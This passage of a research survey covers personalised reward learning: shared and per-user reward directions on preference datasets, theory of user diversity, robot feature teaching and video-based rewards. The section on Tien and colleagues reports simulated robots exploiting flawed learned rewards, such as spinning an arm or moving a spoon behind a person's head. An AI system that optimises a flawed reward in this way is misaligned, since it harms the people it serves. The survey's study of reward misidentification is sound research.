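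The base reward model, used unchanged, predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition did 3.0 points better and LoRe 3.2 points worse, averaged over settings with five or more directions. LoRe had memorised its training data, with an accuracy of 99.5% in training and 61% in the test, compared with 72.5% and 67% for Reward Basis Decomposition. With a single direction, which leaves less room to memorise, LoRe came within half a point of the base model.

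Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while accuracy varied by about 0.2 points between runs. Removing the penalty that keeps δ_u small made no difference, so the penalty does not explain why the personal part did not help. The personal part also did not help the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons each.

Eldagla and colleagues also fitted the model to 140 users and tested it on the other 60. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices, 2.9 points more than the base model and about the same gain as for users seen in training. Fitting a personal part to five comparisons lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 gave 66.1%, so there is no sign that the personal part helped. The drop at five comparisons may be due to chance, because it is about as large as its spread over three runs.

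The shared direction therefore transfers to new people. In a larger check, Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The first half's direction predicted the second half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction. A new user benefits from other users' choices, but the benefit comes from a single reward shared by everyone. The basis and personal weights add no measurable improvement.

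This reward does not transfer as well between datasets. A direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the base model's 63.6% on the same test data, while one fitted to Community Alignment scored 70.5%. A reward that works for held-out people from one dataset may therefore not work for people from another. The two datasets differ in their participants, prompts and responses, so this comparison can't show which difference caused the drop.

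### Planted preferences and another user's direction

A method that finds no personal preferences may be unable to detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore ran two positive controls. The first used 60 simulated users, who each liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. All the users judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. If each user had judged only responses written for them, a single reward could have scored well by recognising which responses suited the user they were written for. For 37% of the distinct pairs of responses, at least two users made opposite choices.

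They scored each user's held-out choices in several ways, including with a direction fitted to another user picked at random. Every user's direction contains what the population has in common, which may account for all of its gain over the base model. But if a user's own direction also scores better than the other user's, it must contain something about that user.

In one run with the simulated users, a single direction for everybody was 52.2% accurate, barely better than guessing, while a user's own direction was 91.1% accurate. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this difference was about zero.

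For the second control, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in the real PRISM embeddings. They picked one direction, removed any existing preference along it, and made half the users favour it and half oppose it. With 15 comparisons per user and a planted signal half the typical size of the difference between two responses, the method's accuracy was 83%, compared with 54% without the signal. PRISM therefore has enough data per person for the method to detect a preference of this kind and strength.

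### Individual preferences the tests could miss

Both controls planted preferences along directions in the frozen embedding, so they don't test whether the embedding contains what real users disagree about. The embedding comes from a single reward model shared by all users, and Barreto and colleagues found that features from such a model were useless for telling their simulated users apart. If the embedding had lost a preference, that would produce the same result that Eldagla and colleagues report, however many comparisons each person made. Eldagla and colleagues tried only one embedding model.

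The planted preferences were also strong and simple, and Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out weaker preferences or ones encoded in another way. For example, a user might want formal answers about work and casual ones about hobbies. Her weights are the same for every prompt, so unless the embedding separates the two situations, these preferences partly cancel and her weight on formality ends up near zero.

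An average over users can also hide large gains for a minority. If one user in a hundred gained 20 points from personal weights and nobody else gained anything, the average would rise by 0.2 points, which is about the spread between runs in the Community Alignment test.

The amount of data also matters, especially in PRISM, where LoRe had fewer than four comparisons per person. PRISM's participants also judged different prompts. If one person chose short answers to questions about cooking and another chose long answers to questions about politics, the difference could come from the people or only from the topics. Shenfeld and colleagues consider the learning problem ill-posed without overlapping judgements, and call for a large dataset in which several people judge the same responses.

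Colón and Rogers found individual differences by asking each person hundreds of similarity questions about the same images. Some of the missing preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment might likewise appear if many users answered hundreds of questions about the same responses. Asking some questions twice would also help to estimate the noise ceiling, without which nobody knows how far an accuracy of 67% is from the best possible.

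More data would not be enough if all the users in a dataset had the same weights, because their choices would contain no information about the directions in which other people differ. Kang proves that learning shared features efficiently depends on how varied the users' weights are.

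## How varied the users must be for shared features to be learnable

Suppose people care about only two differences between a chatbot's answers, brevity and warmth, but everyone whose choices train the shared features cares only about brevity. Their choices contain no information about warmth, however many they make. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) gives the general version for features that are weighted sums of the input. If the training users' heads leave out even one direction of the true representation, no method can recover that direction from their answers. LoRe uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a learner that had found brevity would still have 4,095 independent directions in which warmth might lie.

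When the training heads do cover every direction, proofs from multi-task learning show how much less data a new user needs. In multi-task learning, a task is anything with its own head on shared features, so each user counts as one task.

### What a new user saves

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse nearly the same procedure as the shared-basis methods use. Each of U training users gives n answers, and the new user gives m. In the simplest case the answers are numerical ratings with random noise, and the k features are weighted sums of d input numbers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new user's expected excess error (the error beyond that of the best possible predictor) is at most a constant times

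σ² · [ k·d·log(κn) / (c·n·U) + (k + log(1/δ)) / m ]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, κ compares the largest and smallest spread of the inputs in any direction, and c measures how well the training inputs cover the new user's. The first fraction comes from errors in the shared features and shrinks as the total number of training answers, n·U, grows. The second comes from fitting the new head and depends on k, not d. Learning from the new user alone would give an error of order d/m. With 4,096 input dimensions and ten features, accurate shared features reduce the number of answers needed from the new user by a factor of about 410.

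Learning accurate features takes a lot of data. If we ignore the constants, the logarithms and c, the first fraction is as small as the second only once the training users have given d·m answers in total, which is about 205,000 for a new user who gives 50 answers. Far fewer may be enough if the embeddings vary mainly in a few directions.

Du and colleagues assume that the same true representation works for every user, including the new one, and that the learner's class of functions contains it. The training users' heads must also be spread about evenly over all k directions, which takes at least k users (the theorem requires 2k). The bound is an average over new users whose heads are evenly spread too, and it can be up to k times larger for one fixed new user.

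The training users' inputs must also vary in every direction in which the new user's inputs vary. Otherwise c is 0 and the bound is useless. In the room where the lamp always stood beside the laptop, the difference between the two distances never varied, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a room where it does.

The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that n must be well above d. Each training user would have to give more than 4,096 answers, which is about enough to learn that user's reward without shared features. Du and colleagues extend the result to neural-network features by replacing k·d with a measure of the network's complexity. The new user's part of the error remains about k/m, but this extension requires all users' inputs to come from the same distribution.

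Tripuraneni and colleagues avoid the requirement on each user with a different method. They multiply each answer's squared rating, y², by the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the products of every pair of input numbers. They then average these matrices over all answers and keep the k directions in which the average is largest. If the inputs follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, the average in each direction is a constant plus twice the mean squared weight that users put on that direction. When half the users care only about brevity and half only about warmth, with weights of 1, the average exceeds the constant by 2 × 0.5 = 1 in both directions. When everybody cares only about brevity, it exceeds the constant by 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, so the method can't distinguish warmth from the 4,094 directions that nobody cares about.

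This method needs on the order of d·k² answers in total, and it works even if no single user gives enough to learn a reward. Because it squares the ratings, a user who dislikes warmth is as informative as one who likes it. Squaring also prevents it from learning from choices between two responses, because choices coded as +1 and −1 all square to 1.

### When few users care about a feature

Choices between two responses fall under a theorem by Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*. Their result for yes-or-no answers covers the Bradley–Terry model if the input is the difference between the two responses' embeddings. Up to constants and logarithms, the new user's excess error is at most

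(1/ν) · [ √(d·k² / (n·U)) + √(k/n) ] + √(k/m)

compared with √(d/m) for learning alone. The number ν measures task diversity. It is the mean squared weight that training users put on the direction they care about least, or in matrix terms the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wwᵀ.

If users split evenly between brevity and warmth, ν is 0.5. If one user in a hundred cares about warmth and the rest care about brevity, ν is 0.01, and the part of the bound that comes from the shared features is 50 times larger. That part shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so each user would have to give 2,500 times as many answers to cancel the increase. The bound is an upper limit, so fewer answers may be enough. At ν = 0 the bound is infinite, which agrees with the proof that recovery is impossible.

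In this bound, the term √(k/n) shrinks only when each user gives more answers, so adding users does not reduce it. Barreto and colleagues' bound improves mainly with the number of raters. The difference seems to come from their assumptions: Barreto and colleagues draw raters at random from a population, so a small sample may miss some kinds of people, while Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the training users already cover every direction. Someone collecting preferences should therefore first recruit people whose wishes differ enough, and only then ask each person for more answers.

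The same paper defines diversity for heads that are not weighted sums, such as the small neural networks in *SIRL*. The definition compares the average loss for the training users with the largest possible loss for any new user, after everyone's head is refit to a wrong representation. The training users are diverse if, for any wrong representation, the largest loss is at most the average loss divided by ν, plus a small allowance. Flexible heads can narrow the range of new users the guarantee covers. In one of the paper's examples, there is a single feature, and each user's liking rises with it along a different curve. The guarantee covers only new users whose curves lie close to a weighted average of the training users' curves.

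### Errors that leave no trace in users' choices

Kang studies a language model that learns from a fixed, finite set of users while serving them. In each round, a user sends a prompt and chooses among several responses, and the learner refits the features and heads. Regret here is the gap in reward between the model's top-ranked response and the one the user would like best.

The analysis uses G, the second-moment matrix of the user heads, which is the average of wwᵀ over users, where w is a user's head. Suppose a wrong representation differs from the true one by g(x), a vector with one error per feature. The average of gᵀGg over responses is then the mean squared change in users' rewards. If this average is 0, the error doesn't affect any user's choices.

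Kang measures each feature relative to its average over a reference model's responses to the same prompt, because adding the same amount to every response doesn't change any choices. A distortion therefore affects choices only if it varies between responses. In the table, the learned warmth is 0.5 too high for half the responses and 0.5 too low for the rest. The last column also includes an equal and opposite error in brevity.

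| Users' heads (brevity, warmth) | Trace of the warmth error | Trace of opposite errors in both |
|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 99% (1, 0), 1% (0, 1) | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| All (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| All (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |

The last row shows that shared features may not be learnable even if each one matters to some user. If users weigh brevity and warmth equally, a representation can exchange one for the other without changing their reward, as with the idealised person in *SIRL*.

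When everyone has the head (1, 0), the warmth error does no harm until a user who values warmth arrives. Suppose her head is (0, 1) and two responses have true warmth of 1.0 and 0.6. If the learned feature is 0.5 too low for the warmer response and 0.5 too high for the other, their learned scores are 0.5 and 1.1. She prefers the warmer response about 60% of the time, but even with her correct head the model predicts 35% and recommends the colder one. A negative weight on the learned warmth feature would fix this pair but reverse others that the model had ranked correctly.

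Kang's theorem does not cover this new user, because she was not served during learning. The evidence that such a user cannot be helped comes from the older multi-task results.

### What Kang proves about the users served

Kang's diversity condition considers only errors that matter to the current users. It concerns every alternative model whose heads are close to the true ones but which gives some served user a worse top response. The condition holds if the traces of these alternatives stay above some positive number as their heads approach the true ones. Full rank of G, which means that every possible error affects somebody's reward, is sufficient but not necessary. If everybody has the head (1, 0), the warmth error has a trace of 0, but it doesn't violate the condition because it changes no served user's best response.

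Kang also assumes that the model class contains the truth, that its parameters are bounded and that rewards change smoothly with them. Another assumption is that, for every user and prompt, the best response's reward exceeds the second best's by at least a fixed margin. This is a strong assumption for text, since changing one word often leaves the reward almost the same. Kang defends it as a convention for ignoring differences that people can't perceive. The margin means that a model's regret is either 0 or at least some fixed amount, so a sufficiently accurate model makes no mistakes.

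If the condition holds, the chance of any regret falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. But that limit can be more than nine million times the largest possible regret in one round. Kang's formula gives this figure when rewards lie between −1 and 1, each choice is between two responses, and the wrong models fit the choices only slightly worse than the true one, by 0.01 in average log loss.

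Kang proves that if the condition fails, total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. This holds for every learner whose probability of showing a response stays within a constant factor of the reference model's. The proof uses two possible truths that users' choices barely distinguish but that make different responses best.

However, this failure seems impossible under Kang's assumptions. One lemma in the appendix uses only the margin and the conditions on the model class to show that every model with positive regret fits the choices worse by at least a fixed amount. Another proves that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition. Together they imply that the condition always holds, so the claim that diversity is necessary never applies. This makes sense for users who are already being served, because a mistake that harms one of them shows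 up in that person's own choices. Diversity can still affect how fast the model learns, since an error with a trace of 0.0025 is harder to detect than one with a trace of 0.125.

Kang's simulations fit the theory but don't settle the matter, because Kang never removed diversity or introduced a new user. The main simulation has ten users, ten features, and 100 prompts and 100 possible responses per user. It ran for 400,000 rounds at each of three settings for how strongly the learner favours responses it already ranks highly. At least 99% of the total regret came in the first half of each run, although one run still had a mistake in round 379,720. In separate tests with 10, 50 and 100 users, regret fell roughly exponentially as the number of recorded comparisons rose to 100,000.

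### Checking the condition on real users

To check diversity in the main simulation, Kang combined the variation in the true heads with the feature differences between the best and second-best responses, using the 10% of cases where the two responses were closest. The result was 17.46, which Kang takes as confirmation of diversity. But this number is a sum over directions, so it can be large even when users don't vary in one of them. The smallest eigenvalue of G, 3.05, is better evidence because a positive value means that G has full rank.

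Both calculations use the true heads, which nobody knows for real users. Estimated heads contain noise, which can make users look more varied than they are. Suppose every user's true head is (1, 0) and each estimated weight has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of wwᵀ over the estimates then has 1.09 and 0.09 on its diagonal, so G appears to have full rank. In Community Alignment, where personal weights added no measurable accuracy, the differences between fitted heads could be entirely noise.

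One way to remove the noise is to split each user's answers in two, fit a head to each half on the same frozen features, and multiply one estimate by the other instead of by itself. If the errors in the two halves are independent and average zero, they cancel over many users, and the 0.09 falls to about 0. The features also need a common scale, because rescaling a feature changes the eigenvalues without changing any reward.

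Neither correction helps with a feature that the model never learned. If all the training users have the head (1, 0), meaning they care about brevity but not warmth, a model whose only feature is brevity can explain every choice. Its second-moment matrix is the single number 1, which has full rank. Checking this matrix can show that users hardly differ on the features the model has, but detecting that the warmth feature is missing requires answers from someone who cares about warmth.

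## Robot features and rewards moved to a changed environment or body

When a robot's representation lacks a feature that its owner cares about, the owner's most direct remedy is to teach that feature separately. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu and colleagues let people do this by moving the robot's arm, then tested the learned features in positions and with rewards that the teaching had not covered.

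### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

A feature trace is a sequence of states along which the value of one feature steadily falls. To teach a robot the feature "closeness to a laptop", a person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels safe. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights. She doesn't have to put a number on the distance, a task people do unreliably.

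One trace yields many comparisons, because every earlier state should have a higher feature value than every later one. Traces in the experiments averaged 31 states, which makes 465 pairs, so ten traces give about 4,650. A neural network maps each state to a feature value. Training maximizes the probability of the observed orderings under the Bradley–Terry model, with feature values in place of rewards.

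Correct order within each trace does not make values comparable between traces. Suppose one trace starts just above the laptop and another starts half a metre above it. The network could give values falling from 9 to 8 along the low trace and from 2 to 1 along the high one. Both orders are correct, but a mug far off to the side would count as closer to the laptop than a mug held high above it. A further loss therefore pairs each trace's start with every other start, and each end with every other end. It is smallest when the network gives both states in a pair the same value. Ten traces give 90 such pairs.

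An expert teacher taught six features to a real seven-joint arm this way. Bobu and colleagues measured the error on 10,000 states drawn evenly from everywhere the arm can reach, many of them far from any trace. The error fell with more traces. Four traces were enough for height above the table and for closeness to the laptop. A more complex feature, which took high values above two objects and somewhat lower values between them, needed more. With ten traces, the network learned only its general shape.

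In one of the six tests, the teacher gave traces with the laptop in various places, and the researchers measured the error with the laptop in a place not used in any trace. The network received 27 numbers, the coordinates of the joints and objects, so it could learn to compare the hand's position with the laptop's. Because the laptop moved between traces, the network could not fit them from the hand's coordinates alone.

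Even with the varied traces, the error rose considerably for the moved laptop and for distance to a person when the researchers added nine numbers describing the hand's orientation. The extra inputs had little effect on the error for the other four features, including closeness to a laptop that stayed in one place, so a test in the original scene would have missed most of the increase. The main results come from networks that were given only positions or only orientations, whichever suited the feature. An automatic method chose correctly between the two about 85% of the time.

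### From taught features to rewards

In the easier of two reward experiments, the robot had two features and lacked a third. When someone pushes the robot to correct it, it detects a missing feature by calculating the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Suppose its only features are height and tilt, and someone pushes the arm hard to the side. A tiny push would have produced the same small change in height, so the person was probably correcting something else, and the robot asks for traces.

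Bobu and colleagues compared this with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. They gave that network the two known features as well, and more data, since a demonstration averaged 61 states, about twice as many as a trace. The reward that used the taught feature was still closer to the true reward at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). Paths planned with it also scored better on the true reward over 100 pairs of start and goal positions.

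In the harder experiment, the robot started with no features. It learned one, two or three features from up to ten traces each, then learned the weights from one to three demonstrations. The comparison method received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. Teaching features again produced a more accurate reward overall (p < 0.0001). The difference in behaviour was not significant across all three tasks, because both methods did well when the reward depended only on height. For the two harder tasks, the paper reports p = 0.0097, although its F statistic of 5.75 corresponds to about 0.017.

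In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues summarise this comparison as showing that the taught features had only a third of the alignment error of raw input. But the experiment measured the error of the finished reward, not how well the features could be recovered, so part of the difference may come from how each method learned to combine its inputs.

Novices' features gave weaker results than experts' features. Twelve people, most of them young men and all with a technical background, taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic had ruled out work with the real robot. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to an untrained network's. With one feature missing, a reward that included a novice's feature still outperformed one learned from raw input (p < 0.0001), but this advantage was no longer reliable when the reward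 used only novices' features.

This comparison gave the rival method an advantage, because it learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, and several participants blamed the mouse for their poor traces. Errors also build up as more features are taught. When one feature is taught and the others are correct, most of the reward is sound, but with three noisy features the head has no accurate inputs.

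The novice experiments also include a small test of transfer between people, because an expert's corrections and demonstrations set the weights on features that someone else had taught. But the experimenters had defined the features for everyone beforehand, as in the *SIRL* study, so the expert and the novices had no chance to disagree about what "close to the laptop" means.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

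Bobu and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could compare each learned reward with it everywhere the arm can reach. A real owner's true reward is unknown, so researchers usually check how many held-out comparisons the learned reward predicts correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a reward can do very well on this check and still make a robot fail.

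Tien and colleagues used simulated robots with known true rewards. One had to reach a target, another to feed a person with a spoon, and a third to scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task they trained an expert policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and made it act at random between 0 and 100% of the time. This gave 324 trajectories, ranging from good to very poor. They used a formula to compare all 52,326 pairs by true reward, so the comparisons contained no mistakes. They trained a reward network on these comparisons and tested it on 1,770 pairs of new trajectories. They then trained a new policy to maximise the learned reward.

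| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the failing policy scored 277 on the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. The failing policies also scored higher on the learned reward in the other two tasks. They therefore did not fail because training had stopped too early, and better optimisation would have made the behaviour worse.

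Tien and colleagues call this reliance on spurious correlations causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens during reward learning.

In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The true reward decreases as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, but the network learned to use the signed difference between their positions. In an invented example, a spoon 30 centimetres in front of the mouth scores −30 on both measures, and a spoon at the mouth scores 0 on both. The two measures rank positions the same way until the spoon passes the mouth. At 20 centimetres behind it, the true score is −20 but the learned score is +20, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

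The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the learned reward loses 1 point for each centimetre from the target and gains 0.1 points for each unit of speed. If training distances vary by 20 centimetres and speeds by 5 units, speed shifts the score by at most half a point and rarely changes a comparison. But a robot that spins at 300 units gains 30 points, more than it could gain by reaching the target.

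Held-out comparisons could not reveal either fault, because they came from the same kinds of trajectory as the training data. The robot in the experiments of Tien and colleagues left the familiar states by itself, because the learned reward was highest outside them. In the case of the moved lamp, by contrast, somebody had changed the environment. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* gives a similar example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lay to the right in training. Agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin, a fault that shows once somebody moves it.

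### Which conditions made the confusion worse

In the reaching task, giving the reward network irrelevant inputs greatly harmed the resulting policy. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. The more of these inputs Tien and colleagues removed, the better the policy became. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the input behind the main fault, the difference between spoon and mouth, was relevant.

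Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at scratching only from 0% to 1.3%. The scratching network received all the information it needed (contact, force and how far the tool had moved since the last contact), but did not learn to identify a proper scratch from it. Adding a ready-made feature that recorded a successful scratch improved performance sharply. This supports the idea behind feature traces, although the feature was programmed rather than taught by a person.

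Wrong answers in the training data were particularly hard to detect. A simulated rater that followed the Bradley–Terry model picked the worse trajectory in fewer than 3% of pairs. The policies were much worse than with a perfect rater, but accuracy on held-out comparisons was just as high. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

EPIC, the distance between reward functions introduced by Gleave and colleagues, could mislead in the same way. On the training states of the feeding task, the reward from the error-prone rater was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136) than the reward from the perfect rater was (0.165). On the states that policies visited while maximising a reward, the reward from the perfect rater was closer (0.130, compared with 0.164 for the error-prone rater).

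Hiding a relevant feature hurt performance the most. Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that describe the food from the feeding task. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time, because moving a spoon carefully to a mouth doesn't require counting the pieces of food. A reward learned without those inputs led to a success rate of 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the reward network had them. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A representation can therefore be enough for a robot to perform a task well but not enough for it to learn the task's reward.

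The researchers tried to fix this by penalising the policy for leaving the training states, but performance became even worse, and the policy found ways to exploit the penalty as well. They also report early experiments with collecting new comparisons during training, which would at least cover the states that a faulty reward leads the policy to.

Formulas generated all the preferences in this work, so it doesn't show how people's own answers would differ. It is still strong evidence about testing, because the formulas answered more consistently and far more often than any person would. Such faults remained after 52,000 nearly perfect answers, so they can also remain after a few hundred human ones.

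### Using language to rule out irrelevant inputs

Irrelevant inputs did so much harm in the reaching task that it would help to identify them in advance. *Masked IRL* (Hwang and colleagues, late 2025) uses a language model to do this. A person gives the robot a demonstration and an instruction, and the language model uses both to produce a relevance mask, which marks the components of the state that matter. During training, a masking loss penalises the reward network if its output changes when only the irrelevant components change.

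A demonstration that keeps a mug away from a laptop with a lamp beside it could mean that the person wants to avoid the laptop or the lamp. If the person adds that the laptop must stay dry, the language model can mark the lamp's position as irrelevant, and the loss then trains the network to ignore it. This resolves the ambiguity without any demonstrations with the lamp elsewhere. For a vaguer instruction, such as "be careful", the language model also uses the demonstration to infer what the person probably meant.

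A single reward network, trained on everyone's demonstrations, serves many preferences by taking the instruction as an input. The instruction performs much of the function of the personal head used in other methods.

A mask can only switch off whole inputs. It would suit the spinning arm, where the joint speeds were irrelevant. In the feeding task, the difference between spoon and mouth is relevant, so a correct mask would keep it and the network could still learn the signed version. A mask also can't add a missing feature, such as a completed scratch. The method also depends on the language model's common sense about what matters, so the mask could remove an input that matters to an owner with an unusual concern.

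### Turning rankings of videos into a reward

The rewards described so far used lists of positions, angles and forces. A camera image also contains the table, the background and the robot's own arm, and any of these may correlate with the reward. In *What Matters to You?* (2023), Tian and colleagues introduced Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL) to learn rewards from images, and they extended it a year later in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*. The method is meant to save human effort. On their real robot, collecting 200 preference rankings for one task took about a day.

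The usual approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), here means training a network to turn an image directly into a reward. RAPL instead uses all the human answers to train the representation. The person ranks three videos of the robot, and RAPL trains the representation so that the best video is more similar to the middle one than to the worst. Unlike the similarity in *SIRL*, this one depends on what the person wants in the particular task.

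Tian and colleagues start from an image network that others had trained to classify photographs. In their simulations, they replace its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers and use the human rankings to train only that layer. The rankings therefore determine how the robot combines the features that the earlier layers extract from an image, but they cannot recover details that those layers discard.

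To get a reward, the method compares the robot's video with a video of preferred behaviour using optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match two collections. Here the collections are the frames of the two videos, and the cost of a match is the distance between the frames' representations. Suppose each video has two frames, with these invented costs:

| | Preferred frame 1 | Preferred frame 2 |
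|---|---|---|
| Robot frame A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Robot frame B | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Each frame carries half the weight. Matching A with 1 and B with 2 has a total cost of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, while the opposite matching has a cost of 0.85, so the method uses the first. Each frame's reward is the negative of its share of the cost, which is −0.05 for A and −0.10 for B. In practice, the method uses a slightly smoothed version of this matching, which is faster to compute.

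This reward is highest when the robot matches the preferred video exactly, because the cost can't fall below 0. A network that outputs a free-standing score has no such limit, which is how the spinning arm could earn more than a successful one. A bad state can still have a cost of 0 if its representation happens to equal that of a good state. The matching also ignores the order of the frames, so a video of a fork going into a bowl scores the same when played backwards.

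### The same reward on another robot arm

The main simulated experiments use a Franka robot arm at a table. In the grouping task, the arm should push two objects to a goal area together rather than one at a time. The clutter task adds cubes as distractors, and the arm should move only the longer blocks. For each task, a simulated rater that knows the true reward ranked 150 sets of three videos. Tian and colleagues also supplied ten expert demonstrations as preferred videos. They gave every policy the exact state of the scene and took only the reward from images, so that differences in success come from the reward.

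Policies trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as those trained on the true reward. None of the other methods succeeded much more than 10% of the time. RAPL's success rate fell gradually with fewer rankings, to about 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Even with 300 rankings, RLHF did much worse than RAPL.

Most of the methods compared with RAPL use general-purpose representations not fitted to preferences. MVP learned from first-person videos by filling in hidden parts of images. R3M learned from the same collection, using the order of frames and written descriptions. A third is the photograph classifier without RAPL's adjustment. Temporal cycle consistency (TCC) is closer to the task, since it learns from 500 demonstrations to match frames at the same stage of progress, but it also uses no judgements of which behaviour is better. All of these used the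 same optimal transport reward as RAPL, so their failure shows that the demonstrations and the matching were not enough without a suitable representation. The comparison with RLHF isolates the effect of the representation less well, because RLHF had the same rankings as RAPL but did not use the ten demonstrations in its reward.

To test the change of body, the researchers trained the representation on videos of the Franka arm, froze it, and used the reward to train a Kuka arm. The table gives the average rank correlation between each learned reward and the true reward over 100 videos. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

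| Reward | Fitted to preferences? | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | Yes, simulated | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | Yes, simulated | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MVP, further trained on task images | No | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| MVP | No | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Photograph classifier | No | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M | No | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

The Kuka arm trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about as often as one trained on the true reward, while the other methods' success rates stayed near zero. But RAPL kept only about 80% of its correlation on the new arm, compared with 82% for RLHF, and its lead narrowed from 0.21 to 0.16. RAPL was still ahead on the new arm mainly because its reward was better to begin with, not because it transferred better.

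A correlation of 0.47 was enough for good behaviour here, whereas the rewards of Tien and colleagues predicted over 90% of comparisons but produced bad behaviour. The two measures are not directly comparable, but neither shows where a reward is highest, which is what matters once a robot optimises it. RAPL's expert videos probably help by placing that maximum at good behaviour.

In a simpler simulation, where flat shapes push objects across a surface, a new body even did better than the old one. The researchers trained the representation on videos of a short stick, which succeeded at grouping the objects about 60% of the time. A longer stick trained with the same reward succeeded about 80% of the time, because its size makes it easier to keep the objects together. The reward had evidently captured something about the objects, not just how a short stick moves.

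In these tests, the arm changed while the objects, the goal area and the rater's wishes stayed the same. Tian and colleagues found that RAPL's representation responded mostly to the objects and the goal, and less to the arm than RLHF's did, which would explain why a new arm did little harm. This finding is no reason to expect the same in a new kitchen, where the objects and background change too.

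### Twenty rankings from a real person

The 2024 paper also tests RAPL on a real Franka arm with human feedback. In each of three tasks, the robot could already do the job but often in a way the user disliked. It gripped a cup by the inside instead of the handle, squeezed a bag of chips in the middle, or held a fork by the tines and dropped it into a bowl from too high up. The user ranked the robot's videos 20 times per task. Tian and colleagues then used RAPL's reward to generate 200 artificial rankings, with which they adjusted the robot's policy. Finally, the user judged the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 arrangements of each scene.

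| Source of the rankings that adjusted the policy | Human rankings used | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original policy | 0 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| RAPL | 20 | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| RLHF | 20 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| RLHF, more answers | 60 | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| The user directly | 100 | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| TCC | 0 | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| MVP | 0 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| R3M | 0 | 40% | 0% | 10% |

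RAPL and the user's 100 direct rankings both averaged 67% over the three tasks, which is the basis for the claim that RAPL needs a fifth of the human effort. Among the general-purpose representations, TCC and MVP each averaged 37% and R3M averaged 17%. With 15 trials per figure, individual differences are uncertain. A score of 80%, or 12 successes out of 15, is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%, and RAPL's lead over TCC on the chips is one or two trials.

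These are the only RAPL results based on human judgements, and they don't test transfer to a new body because the same arm appeared in the ranked videos and the final test. The evidence that a reward fitted to preferences transfers to a different arm comes entirely from simulations in which a formula instead of a person supplied the preferences.

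## Image models fitted to human similarity judgements, tested on other tasks

RAPL adjusted an image network with rankings from the same task the robot then had to learn. A harder test is to adjust an image model to match people's judgements about ordinary photographs, then use it for tasks those judgements did not concern. If the model also improves on those tasks, it has learned something more general from the judgements than how to predict them.

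### Reweighting a network's features

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, collected six sets of 120 photographs. Five sets each showed a single category (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture or vegetables), and the sixth was mixed. More than 1,200 people rated how similar two pictures from the same set were, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs in a set.

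They compared these ratings with networks already trained to classify pictures from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The best network, VGG, describes each picture by 4,096 numbers. Peterson and colleagues predicted the similarity of pictures i and j as

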